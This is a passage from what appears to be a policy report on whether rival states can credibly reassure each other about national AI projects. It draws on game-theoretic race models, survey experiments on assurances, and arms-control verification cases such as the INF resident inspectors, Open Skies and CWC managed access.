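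Coe and Vaynman name three other things that ease the trade-off. Better sensors let a rival check more from outside. Open societies are easier to watch without their cooperation. A trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, though each side has to believe that the other has not recruited the inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes giving that job to an AI system, which would examine code and commands on site and issue only a verdict. It describes the idea as speculative.

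The naval treaties of the interwar years fit the theory well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards are hard to hide and a battleship takes years to build. The powers failed to limit air and land forces, where factories and conscripts could switch quickly to military use and France wanted inspections but Britain resisted them. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would find stocks so low that Britain's safety depended on nobody knowing. Revealing the shortage would have worried Britain's French ally as well as encouraging its enemies.

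It is harder to say how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Other factors also affect whether rivals agree. According to New Books Network's summary of the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

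### Choosing what to reveal

Governments can publish some facts and keep others secret. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* studies a related choice in long peacetime rivalries, where a state can reveal a secret military capability to gain political influence or hide it so that it will still work in a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the adversary might struggle to counter it, while one that is unique and easy to counter should stay hidden.

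The article's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal and conceal at the same time. For example, a navy can let everyone know that it can hit ships at a certain range while hiding how its missiles work.

Green and Long write about displays of strength, whereas a reassuring state wants to show its limits. Still, their two questions are useful: could the state replace whatever the disclosure puts at risk, and could the rival use the information? A rival can't do much with a national total of AI chips, but it could do a great deal with the place and date of a decisive training run, which the developer might not be able to move in time. Holmes's point suggests that a government could report a run's size and withhold its location, but a suspicious rival would then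 have trouble checking the report.

### When disclosure makes an attack more likely

The attack rule for pledges can take account of this by including the chance that an attack works. A rival should attack when

P(success) × feared loss > cost of attack

The feared loss is what the rival expects to lose if it leaves the project alone. In the earlier example, this was 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 120. An attack with a 0.4 chance of success would reduce that loss by an expected 0.4 × 120 = 48, slightly less than its cost of 50, so the rival holds back.

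Now suppose the government discloses its main AI sites to show that the project is less advanced than the rival thinks. The disclosure also reveals where to attack, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 0.8. The rival will now attack unless its feared loss is below 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5.

| | Feared loss | Chance an attack works | Value of attacking | Attack at a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
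| No disclosure | 120 | 0.4 | 48 | No |
| Disclosure that calms the rival a little | 80 | 0.8 | 64 | Yes |
| Disclosure that calms the rival a lot | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | No |

The middle row shows the worrying case, in which the rival believes what it sees and is a third less afraid, but attacks a project it would otherwise have left alone. If disclosure doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, it must also halve the loss the rival fears just to keep the incentive to attack unchanged.

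The effect of disclosure depends on how much the rival already knew. If satellites and spies had given it a 0.7 chance of success, an attack would have been worth 84 without any disclosure, and the rival would have attacked. Disclosing the sites would then add little to its targeting and might save the project. A government should therefore find out what its rivals can already see before deciding what to disclose, since revealing that information gives up almost nothing.

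Disclosure can also provoke an attack by showing the rival that the threat is greater than it thought. Suppose the rival puts the chance that the project will yield a decisive advantage at 0.3 because it thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If an attack has a 0.4 chance of success, the rival doesn't attack. If the government then proves that the figure is 0.5, the feared loss rises to 200 and attacking is worth 80. The disclosure has removed the doubt that was preventing an attack, even if it gives away nothing about targets. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes a broader version of this point. In its model, states must estimate shifts in power, whereas standard models assume that they foresee them. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

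A government whose project is close to success may therefore prefer to say nothing. Silence would work less well if harmless projects routinely disclosed their status, because rivals would start to take silence as a sign that a project is a threat.

### Information in a race

Learning about a rival might also lead a developer to hurry and take less care, and the risk of an accident is one reason a state might sabotage a project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites two formal studies of races to support the view that racers trade safety for speed. Both studies also examine what happens when racers know more about one another.

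*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals the care it took. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. The more hostile the teams are, the less they value a rival's safe win. A bitter enemy values it at 0, the same as a disaster, while a milder rival might value it at 0.5.

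They found that the danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them and, to their surprise, with how much the teams know. Solving the game for two teams, whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Bitter enemies | Milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
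| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams that don't know anyone's position, including their own, choose a moderate or high level of care, since any of them might be ahead. When every team knows all the positions, a leader facing a bitter enemy can take only as much care as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.2, it chooses a care level of 0.2 out of 1, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If it took more care, the other team could overtake it by taking none. A leader that is far ahead can be much more careful.

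In the table, the harm in the two-team race appears to come from teams learning their own capability. A government usually has some idea of how its own project is doing, so disclosure between governments would move them from the middle row to the bottom one. That leaves the risk unchanged for bitter enemies and lowers it for milder rivals. Armstrong and his colleagues' warning about information is therefore a weaker argument against mutual disclosure than it first appears.

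Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a less rigid model, in which a lead improves a team's chance of winning but may not settle the race. In this model, disclosure makes teams more reckless when they learn they are close together and more careful when they learn they are far apart. The gain in safety usually outweighs the loss, so a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability is often safer than one in which each team knows only its own. Races in the model are also usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

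These results depend heavily on assumptions about what teams want and what they can do. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams play only once and learn nothing useful from a rival's disclosure except its position. Most importantly for sabotage, no team can attack another. A large, visible lead makes that race safer because the leader has less pressure to cut corners, but it is also the situation most likely to frighten the other side into sabotage. A close race would cause less fear of domination but more corner-cutting. Disclosure can therefore reduce one of these risks while increasing the other, and neither study captures both.

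Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing might make sense only if the rival is certain to race, which they think implausible. If they are right, evidence that a rival is not racing would be valuable, because it would remove the best reason for starting. A government could supply some of that evidence without revealing any capabilities, for example by showing that it has no crash programme. People who favour racing, however, treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are correct, proof that the rival is holding back would change nothing.

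### Should projects stay vulnerable?

Advocates of MAIM think that rivals should be able to sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. They want states to reach similar formal understandings not to harden their data centres, and they warn that even rumours of hardening could cause alarm. They also think openness protects ordinary business, because a rival that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre running consumer services has no reason to attack the data centre.

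Others draw the opposite lesson, that an easy target invites attack. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy depends on making the American AI industry hard to knock out, and Coe and Vaynman's security requirement reflects the same fear. The nuclear comparison partly supports this view. The 1972 treaty left cities exposed, but both powers spent heavily to protect their missiles in silos and submarines, because missiles that were easy to destroy would tempt an enemy to strike first. An AI project that could soon dominate a rival resembles an exposed missile, because the rival could remove the threat by destroying it. A data centre that mainly supports the economy is more like a city, because it is valuable to its owner but does not endanger others.

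MAIM works if a rival would attack a recursion but leave everything else alone. Suppose the rival fears a loss of 300 from a recursion and 40 from ordinary AI development, and an attack costs 50. Under the attack rule, it would attack the recursion if the chance of success were above 17 per cent, but it would not attack ordinary development even if success were certain. Exposure is then safe and supports deterrence. If suspicion raises the rival's feared loss from ordinary development to 120, it will attack that too once the chance of success passes 42 per cent. Exposure then has to keep the chance of success between 17 and 42 per cent, so that the rival would attack a recursion but not ordinary development.

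Disclosure is riskier when the rival loses little by sabotaging a project. If it loses only 10 by attacking covertly, it will sabotage even a project from which it fears a loss of 40, as long as the attack has more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Openness that would be harmless if a missile strike were the rival's only option could then invite repeated small, deniable attacks.

Patell and Guest note that writers on preventive conflict differ widely on how likely it is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. The choice between exposure and protection depends on narrower questions that evidence could help settle. The most important is whether outsiders can tell a recursion from ordinary development, because if they can't, a rival will fear both and exposure will endanger both. Almost as important are how little effort effective sabotage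 would take and how long it would set a project back. MAIM also depends on developers holding back because they expect an attack, and the RAND critics doubt that they would. If developers would race anyway, leaving their projects exposed would lead to more attacks without preventing any recursions.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention joint off-switches, which would let more than one state shut a project down. A rival could then halt a dangerous run without learning where to send a missile or how to break into the network. But each government would be reluctant to agree, because the other might use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

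## Experiments and exercises on whether assurances are believed

The models assume that a rival treats each promise or disclosure as evidence and adjusts its fears accordingly, but real people may ignore strong evidence or take comfort from weak evidence. Researchers usually test this with survey experiments, in which they describe the same fictional crisis to a large sample of people, vary one or two details and compare the answers. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from those details. Others use games in which participants' choices affect what they earn.

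### A record of restraint

Patell and Guest expect assurances to carry more weight when they come from a government with a reputation for restraint. They cite *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), which reports an experiment that surveyed 1,028 American adults in March 2018. The experiment concerns coercion, where a state makes a demand and threatens punishment if the other side refuses. Coercion also depends on an assurance that the other side won't be punished if it complies, because a government that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in.

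Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses, which American experts take to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea. Cebul and colleagues randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had a record of restraint. China had either spent five years honouring a 2020 deal with Vietnam to divide the Paracel Islands or recently pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

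Respondents then judged how likely China was to keep challenging US forces even if Washington gave way. On a scale from 0 to 4, their confidence in China's assurance averaged 1.72 without the record of restraint and 2.06 with it. Chinese military superiority lowered confidence by 0.18, which fits the commitment problem, in which people trust a promise less when the state making it is stronger.

A record of restraint therefore moved respondents from mild distrust to seeing the odds as roughly even. If the scale is read loosely as a probability, the chance they gave of China seeking further gains fell by eight or nine percentage points. That drop would not prevent the attack in the earlier example, where the rival puts the chance of abuse at 40 per cent and attacks unless it falls below about 17 per cent. It would be enough if the rival started at 20 per cent.

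The record also affected which policy respondents preferred. They chose among four, from accepting China's demand to rejecting it at all costs, and those who read about Chinese restraint were about 13 per cent less willing to resist. They were no less likely to believe China's threat, so a state may be able to reassure others without looking weak.

Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to give in, even though it made them trust China less. It raised their belief in the threat by about 0.40, more than twice as much as it lowered their confidence in the assurance. This effect probably would not carry over to preventive sabotage, because a government that fears a rival's AI project usually has no demand it could accept to end the danger.

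Another limitation of the experiment is that China both went back on a deal and behaved aggressively when it pressed Vietnam for more, so respondents may have reacted to the aggression rather than the broken promise. But broken promises do seem to matter in their own right. Americans who hear that a Chinese arms build-up violates an earlier commitment to peace have less faith in China's future commitments than those who hear only about the build-up. The same news about Japan, an ally, reduces their faith in Japan's commitments less.

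### Do costs persuade more than words?

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They then learned which kind of cost X would incur for sending this signal and how large it was (0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly"), and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

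| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For every kind of signal except reducible costs, ratings were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the drops were small enough to be due to chance. This fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of commitment. If so, a government that makes only a minor concession may fail to calm its rival.

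Reducible costs did best, which is encouraging for the proposal to put AI chips in escrow. Instalment costs did worst, and even an instalment cost of 10 did not make the threat reliably more believable than a cost of 0. Paying to host inspectors at a data centre year after year is an instalment cost, so the expense may reassure a rival less than what the inspectors find.

However, the table is a poor guide to which kind of cost is best overall. The four signals should have been equally believable at a cost of 0, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. For every kind of cost except reducible costs, that gap is larger than the gain from raising the cost from 0 to 10. The wording of each scenario evidently affected people a good deal, so comparisons within a row are the safest.

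Costless threats also had more effect than the theory of cheap talk predicts. In the sunk-cost version, 54 per cent of respondents found a costless threat credible. In Quek's earlier signalling games, which used real incentives, 51 per cent of online players and 56 per cent of players in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) backed down when faced with a costless threat. But all these signals were threats, and people may believe a costless threat more readily than a costless promise.

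Quek's earlier games also measured what a signal reveals and how people respond to it. Players who were more determined to fight were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying was evidence of determination. Players who received the signal should therefore have backed down more often, but they were just as likely to back down without it.

People can also trust assurances that they shouldn't. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the promises that took more effort more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients did not say they thought those promises were more reliable, so they may have been responding to the effort itself. A government could therefore win trust with a gesture that takes a lot of effort but proves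 nothing about its intentions.

Tying hands depends on the rival recognising that its opponent would be punished for breaking its word. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* tested this with 1,404 Americans, who correctly recognised that the public in a threatening country would punish a leader for backing down. This is encouraging for public pledges, but the respondents were judging threats, and Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a broken promise of restraint. Cebul and colleagues cite a survey by Jack Levy and others in which Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out, but a later attempt to replicate that result failed.

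The models' prediction that costly acts persuade more than words is therefore only partly right. High costs usually made a signal more credible and low ones usually didn't, while words alone had some effect. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of reassurance supports this conclusion, since the effects were smaller than predicted. None of these studies tested the costs that Patell and Guest think a decisive advantage would require, which would be far larger than a 10 on a survey can represent.

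### Signals that reach the wrong people

A signal can raise average trust even if it persuades only people who were already inclined to trust. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. They found that the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. Costly signals pushed opinions further apart, because people accepted evidence that fitted their existing beliefs and dismissed evidence that did not.

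Suppose half the senior officials in a rival government think there is a 15 per cent chance that the leading state would abuse a decisive advantage, and the other half put it at 45 per cent. A costly signal cuts the first group's estimate to 5 per cent and leaves the second group's unchanged. The average falls from 30 to 25 per cent, but no official changes position on an attack. Under the earlier attack rule, with a tolerance of about 17 per cent, the first group already opposed an attack and the second group still favours one.

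The signal might still matter later. If the chance that the project yields a decisive advantage rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the tolerance falls to 10 per cent. Officials who had stayed at 15 per cent would then support an attack, but those the signal had moved to 5 per cent would not. Reassuring people who are already calm can therefore keep a coalition against sabotage together, though it won't help if the suspicious officials make the decision.

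Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found another bias in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. People took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted reassuring signals. If officials think similarly, hardening one data centre could alarm a rival more than opening another to inspectors would reassure it. The order of events might also matter, since a disclosure would have to overcome any alarm the rival already felt.

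### From survey respondents to officials

Cebul and colleagues surveyed members of the public, most of whom have never had to decide whether to attack another country. They defend this partly on the grounds that public opinion influences governments. They also cite research showing that elites tend to reason further ahead, consider their opponents' point of view more and be more patient. Judging an assurance means thinking about what the other side will do later, so they argue that if the public responds to assurances, officials probably do too. They expect the effects on elites to be in the same direction, though not necessarily the same size. Their results were similar among respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. Quek mentions a study in which a very senior sample responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

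The remaining differences between elites and the public could matter for sabotage. The same research suggests that elites are less inclined to gamble to avoid a loss. A preventive attack is such a gamble, so public surveys might exaggerate elites' appetite for it. But in the bargaining models, elites' greater patience makes a preventive attack more attractive, because a government that cares more about the distant future has more reason to fear being dominated in it.

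Respondents' nationality may matter more than their seniority. Cebul, Kertzer and Kim and their colleagues all studied Americans, and the respondents in Cebul's experiment were judging China. The results are therefore better evidence of whether Chinese restraint could reassure Washington than of whether American restraint could reassure Beijing, which is the problem Patell and Guest address. Chinese officials have their own beliefs about the United States and might dismiss different evidence than Americans would.

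Survey respondents read a page and answer at once, while officials in a real crisis argue in groups, receive new intelligence and live with the results over a longer period. Survey experiments can show that a record of restraint increases trust, but not how long the effect lasts or whether it persists after a suspicious colleague argues against it.

Thomas Christensen's study of Mao Zedong's telegrams from the Korean War, cited by Cebul and colleagues, provides a rough historical check. After American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States had aggressive aims, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. The crossing influenced him more than the promises did, which is the direction Kim's finding would suggest.

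They also describe how Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, reassured his neighbours after defeating Austria and France. He did not annex Austrian territory and bound Germany into treaties, which helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for decades. His successors reversed the policy. Libya's leader Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against him under a different president. Both cases show that a state's intentions can change after it has reassured others, which a survey about a single leader at a single moment cannot capture.

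### What tabletop exercises and expert surveys can add

In a tabletop exercise, teams play governments and a moderator tells them the results of their moves. This format suits the study of AI rivalry because teams can choose to spy, sabotage, inspect or disclose, while a survey usually offers a few fixed answers. Rival teams can also respond, for example by using a disclosure to plan an attack.

The moderator's assumptions strongly influence what happens in an exercise. A moderator who tells the teams that sabotage is easy will probably see more of it. Exercises are therefore more useful for learning how players reason and which options they overlook than for estimating how likely sabotage is.

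They are also small. Suppose 24 teams play the same scenario, and half of them face a rival that discloses its main sites. Three of those 12 teams attack, compared with six of the other 12. Even if disclosure made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in five. Organisers would have to run the same game many times to test a measure, and experienced officials rarely have time for that.

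Researchers can reach more people with expert surveys and ask directly about the quantities in the attack rule. They could ask Chinese and American specialists how likely a decisive advantage is, how likely its owner would be to abuse it, and what an attack would cost, then describe a measure such as escrow or resident inspectors and ask again. Individual answers would matter more than the average because they would show whether the measure had changed the minds of people who had favoured an attack.

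## Arms-control cases: declarations, overflights and resident inspectors

Rival governments have announced their military exercises to each other, photographed each other's bases from the air and stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants. They agreed to these measures while they still had secrets to protect, and the terms limited what the other side could learn.

### Advance notice of military exercises

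During the Cold War, a large military exercise could hide preparations for an invasion. In 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to announce exercises in Europe beforehand. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The notice gave the purpose, dates, units, weapons and map coordinates. States also exchanged calendars of planned exercises every November, and none could hold an exercise of more than 75,000 troops without announcing it by the November two years before.

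Each state could send two observers to the larger exercises. The host briefed and guided them, but did not have to show them restricted sites. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, and the host could not delay it by disputing the reasons. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, and they then had 48 hours to search the area by land or air. The host could close off sensitive points if it kept them small, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

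Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, found no estimate of the inspection system's cost but thought it must be low, because the inspectors needed no expensive equipment or special training. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, says that military establishments in several countries strongly resisted on-site inspection. He thinks there were too few inspections to do much to prevent a surprise attack, and that their main value was to create confidence that states meant to comply.

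Later versions, called the Vienna Documents, lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops and required the host to invite observers at 13,000. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the threshold for observers, and Western governments suspected the true number was much higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded within two weeks.

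A rule that developers report training runs above a certain number of FLOP (arithmetic operations) would have the same weakness, because a developer could plan a run just below the threshold. Notice of a training run would also help an attacker more than notice of a military exercise, because troops are armed and go home within weeks, while a training run may stay in the same building for months.

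### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory. President Eisenhower had proposed the idea in 1955, but Soviet leaders rejected it as spying. The United States agreed to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, a state that wanted to fly over another gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submitted a flight plan. The host could examine the aircraft, put its own people on board or insist on supplying the plane, but it could not close an area just because it was secret. Secrets were protected mainly by limiting the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so they could not make out anything much smaller. Any member could obtain the pictures from any flight, so countries without satellites gained the most.

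The members flew more than 1,500 missions, but Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia's breakaway regions, and the United States responded with limits of its own. The American observation planes dated from the 1960s, and in 2020 the government shelved plans to replace them. The United States left the treaty that November, and Russia left in December 2021.

Washington also accused Russia of using the pictures to plan precision strikes on American and European infrastructure. The accusation illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security. The treaty's defenders replied that Russian satellites could photograph the same places. If so, the flights gave Russia little help with targeting, but Washington also learned little about Russia from them.

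### Resident inspectors at two missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Most inspections were short visits, but each country could also keep resident observers at one of the other's plants that had worked on the banned missiles. American negotiators in particular insisted on resident observers, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

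The Americans were worried about a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed. According to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. One difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister. In return, the Soviet Union could monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

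From July 1988 each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and watch the exits, but they could not go inside. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile before it reached the gate. The inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles and take images of the contents of missile canisters. Eight times a year they could look inside a canister, but the missile had to stay in it. They could not examine vehicles too small or too light to carry a banned missile.

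The host could reject individual inspectors, and its escorts observed and signed for the measurements. In a letter reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, an American nurse at Votkinsk described 30 people confined to about 2.5 acres, who had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave and were often refused.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the American inspectors at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner for measuring vehicles, while the Soviet team at Magna had four cameras and a long striped pole. The Soviet inspectors had an easier task because Magna no longer made anything that resembled a banned missile.

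### The X-ray dispute of 1990

The Americans planned to tell the missiles apart with CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the second stage through the canister. They declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the safety procedures, the joint operating rules and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviets would not let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant watch in a building in the American compound while their governments conferred.

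On 9 March the Soviets moved the railcar out without a scan. The American commander protested and asked to see inside the canister, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day without X-rays. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called this probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty so far. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on procedural changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. The Americans were scanning railcars by the end of the month.

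The inspectors could look inside the first canister because the treaty gave them a second way to check. A four-week dispute also mattered little, because a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the military balance. If AI systems were designing their own successors, a rival might be unwilling to wait four weeks for an answer.

Cost was a drawback of permanent monitoring. Krass cites an estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that the two sites cost the United States an average of $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars. That was about ten times the cost of a full year's quota of short inspections, and he doubts that the extra benefit was worth it. American and Soviet negotiators discussed permanent monitoring at four or five sites in each country for START, their next nuclear treaty, but settled on one. Krass also notes that hosting an inspection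 usually costs more than conducting one, because the host has to hide its legitimate secrets. Magna was a working private factory where 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week, and its owner had to train the whole workforce in the treaty and security precautions.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, by which time the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). When the United States later accused Russia of fielding a new banned missile, the treaty no longer gave it the right to inspect the missile. Russia refused a voluntary inspection in December 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear Dispute* (2018), and the treaty lapsed the following August.

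### Declared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, these countries declare their nuclear material and give the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building to find where someone could remove material. They return to measure the material, check the operator's accounts, and install seals and cameras.

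Countries originally had to submit a plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. To plan its checks before construction is finished, the agency has since 1992 asked for designs as soon as a government decides to build. Governments can reject particular inspectors, and routine inspections are normally limited to agreed points. A country can show inspectors its most sensitive designs on its own premises without handing over copies.

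In the mid-1990s the IAEA spent about $70 million a year on this system. Because the system treats all countries alike and concentrates inspections where there is the most nuclear material, by Krass's account about 60 per cent of the money was spent on Germany and Japan, and at least 85 per cent on countries that posed virtually no threat. An AI inspectorate that focused on the places with the most chips would have less of this problem, since it would spend most of its time in the United States and China, the countries most worried about each other.

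The main weakness of checking declarations is that it can miss undeclared work, as happened in Iraq. Inspectors found nothing wrong at Iraq's declared sites, while for more than ten years it ran a large secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The system did better in North Korea, where plutonium samples from the first inspections did not match the government's declaration. North Korea then refused the further inspections that might have explained the mismatch.

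After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA drew up a voluntary Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which can last for years. A training run leaves no such traces, so an inspector who arrived after an undeclared one would depend on records that the operator could have deleted.

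### Managed access at chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors visit commercial as well as military sites. Companies report on plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years.

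Companies and armed forces could accept such broad access because the convention also lets the host cover or withhold items unrelated to the question being checked, an arrangement called managed access. During a challenge inspection the host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden violates the convention.

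The host can also ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random and not see the rest. If a site has 40 rooms and the host has hidden a violation in two of them, inspectors who choose 10 rooms have a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, and inspectors who choose 20 have a 76 per cent chance. The host does not know which rooms they will choose, so it cannot clean only those in advance. The method works less well if the host can move the evidence during the visit, which is easier with software than with chemical equipment.

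Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared weapons in 2023. The convention was less successful in Syria, which joined in 2013. Inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration of its stockpile, and international investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks. As in Iraq, inspectors found it easier to deal with declared items than undeclared ones.

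### Why drug companies opposed inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The main American drug industry association opposed routine visits. Chemical manufacturers had helped design inspections for their own industry, but drug companies thought they had more to lose.

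A drug company's most valuable secret may be an engineered microbe and the conditions in which it grows. An inspector could carry that microbe away on a swab, and a competitor could grow more of it. Visitors might also contaminate a sterile production line. The same fermentation tanks can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors could not clear a company just by looking at its equipment. An unfounded suspicion could then damage its reputation.

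The companies also doubted that visits would catch a government cheating, because it could do the work in a small laboratory and clean up quickly. The US government rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making violations much easier to detect.

AI companies have similar reasons to object. Like the microbe, a model's weights are small, easily copied and worth far more than the equipment around them. A company can cover a machine to protect its design, but an inspector can't find out what a model can do without learning something about the model itself.

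### Yes-or-no answers about warheads

Nuclear warheads are harder to verify, because the evidence that a warhead is real is secret. An information barrier hides the underlying data and gives the inspector only a yes-or-no answer.

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors sometimes had to confirm that a former SS-20 base now held only SS-25s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how they measured neutrons from outside the missile canister to tell whether it held one warhead, as on an SS-25, or three, as on an SS-20. The inspectors learned little else, although both sides recorded the readings.

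Under the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia wanted the IAEA to verify that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not used in new ones, but the plutonium's exact shape, mass and composition were secret. Engineers designed a system to measure radiation from a sealed container and compare it with agreed thresholds. The inspector saw only a light, not the measurements, and green meant that the container held weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass.

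The host worried that the device might secretly record data, and the inspector worried that the host had rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical devices, then randomly choose one to use and another for the inspector to take apart. Even a device that worked properly would show only that the object met the thresholds, and a lump of plutonium that had never been in a warhead might meet them too. The three parties finished most of the technical work in 2002 but never put the system into use.

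In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge method for confirming that two objects match without revealing anything else. The inspector would fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach one detector, the host would secretly load that detector with a count of 700 beforehand, so that the total came to 1,000. The host would do the same for every detector, so a genuine warhead would bring them all to 1,000. A fake that let 400 neutrons reach the first detector would bring its total to 1,100, showing the inspector that the warhead did not match.

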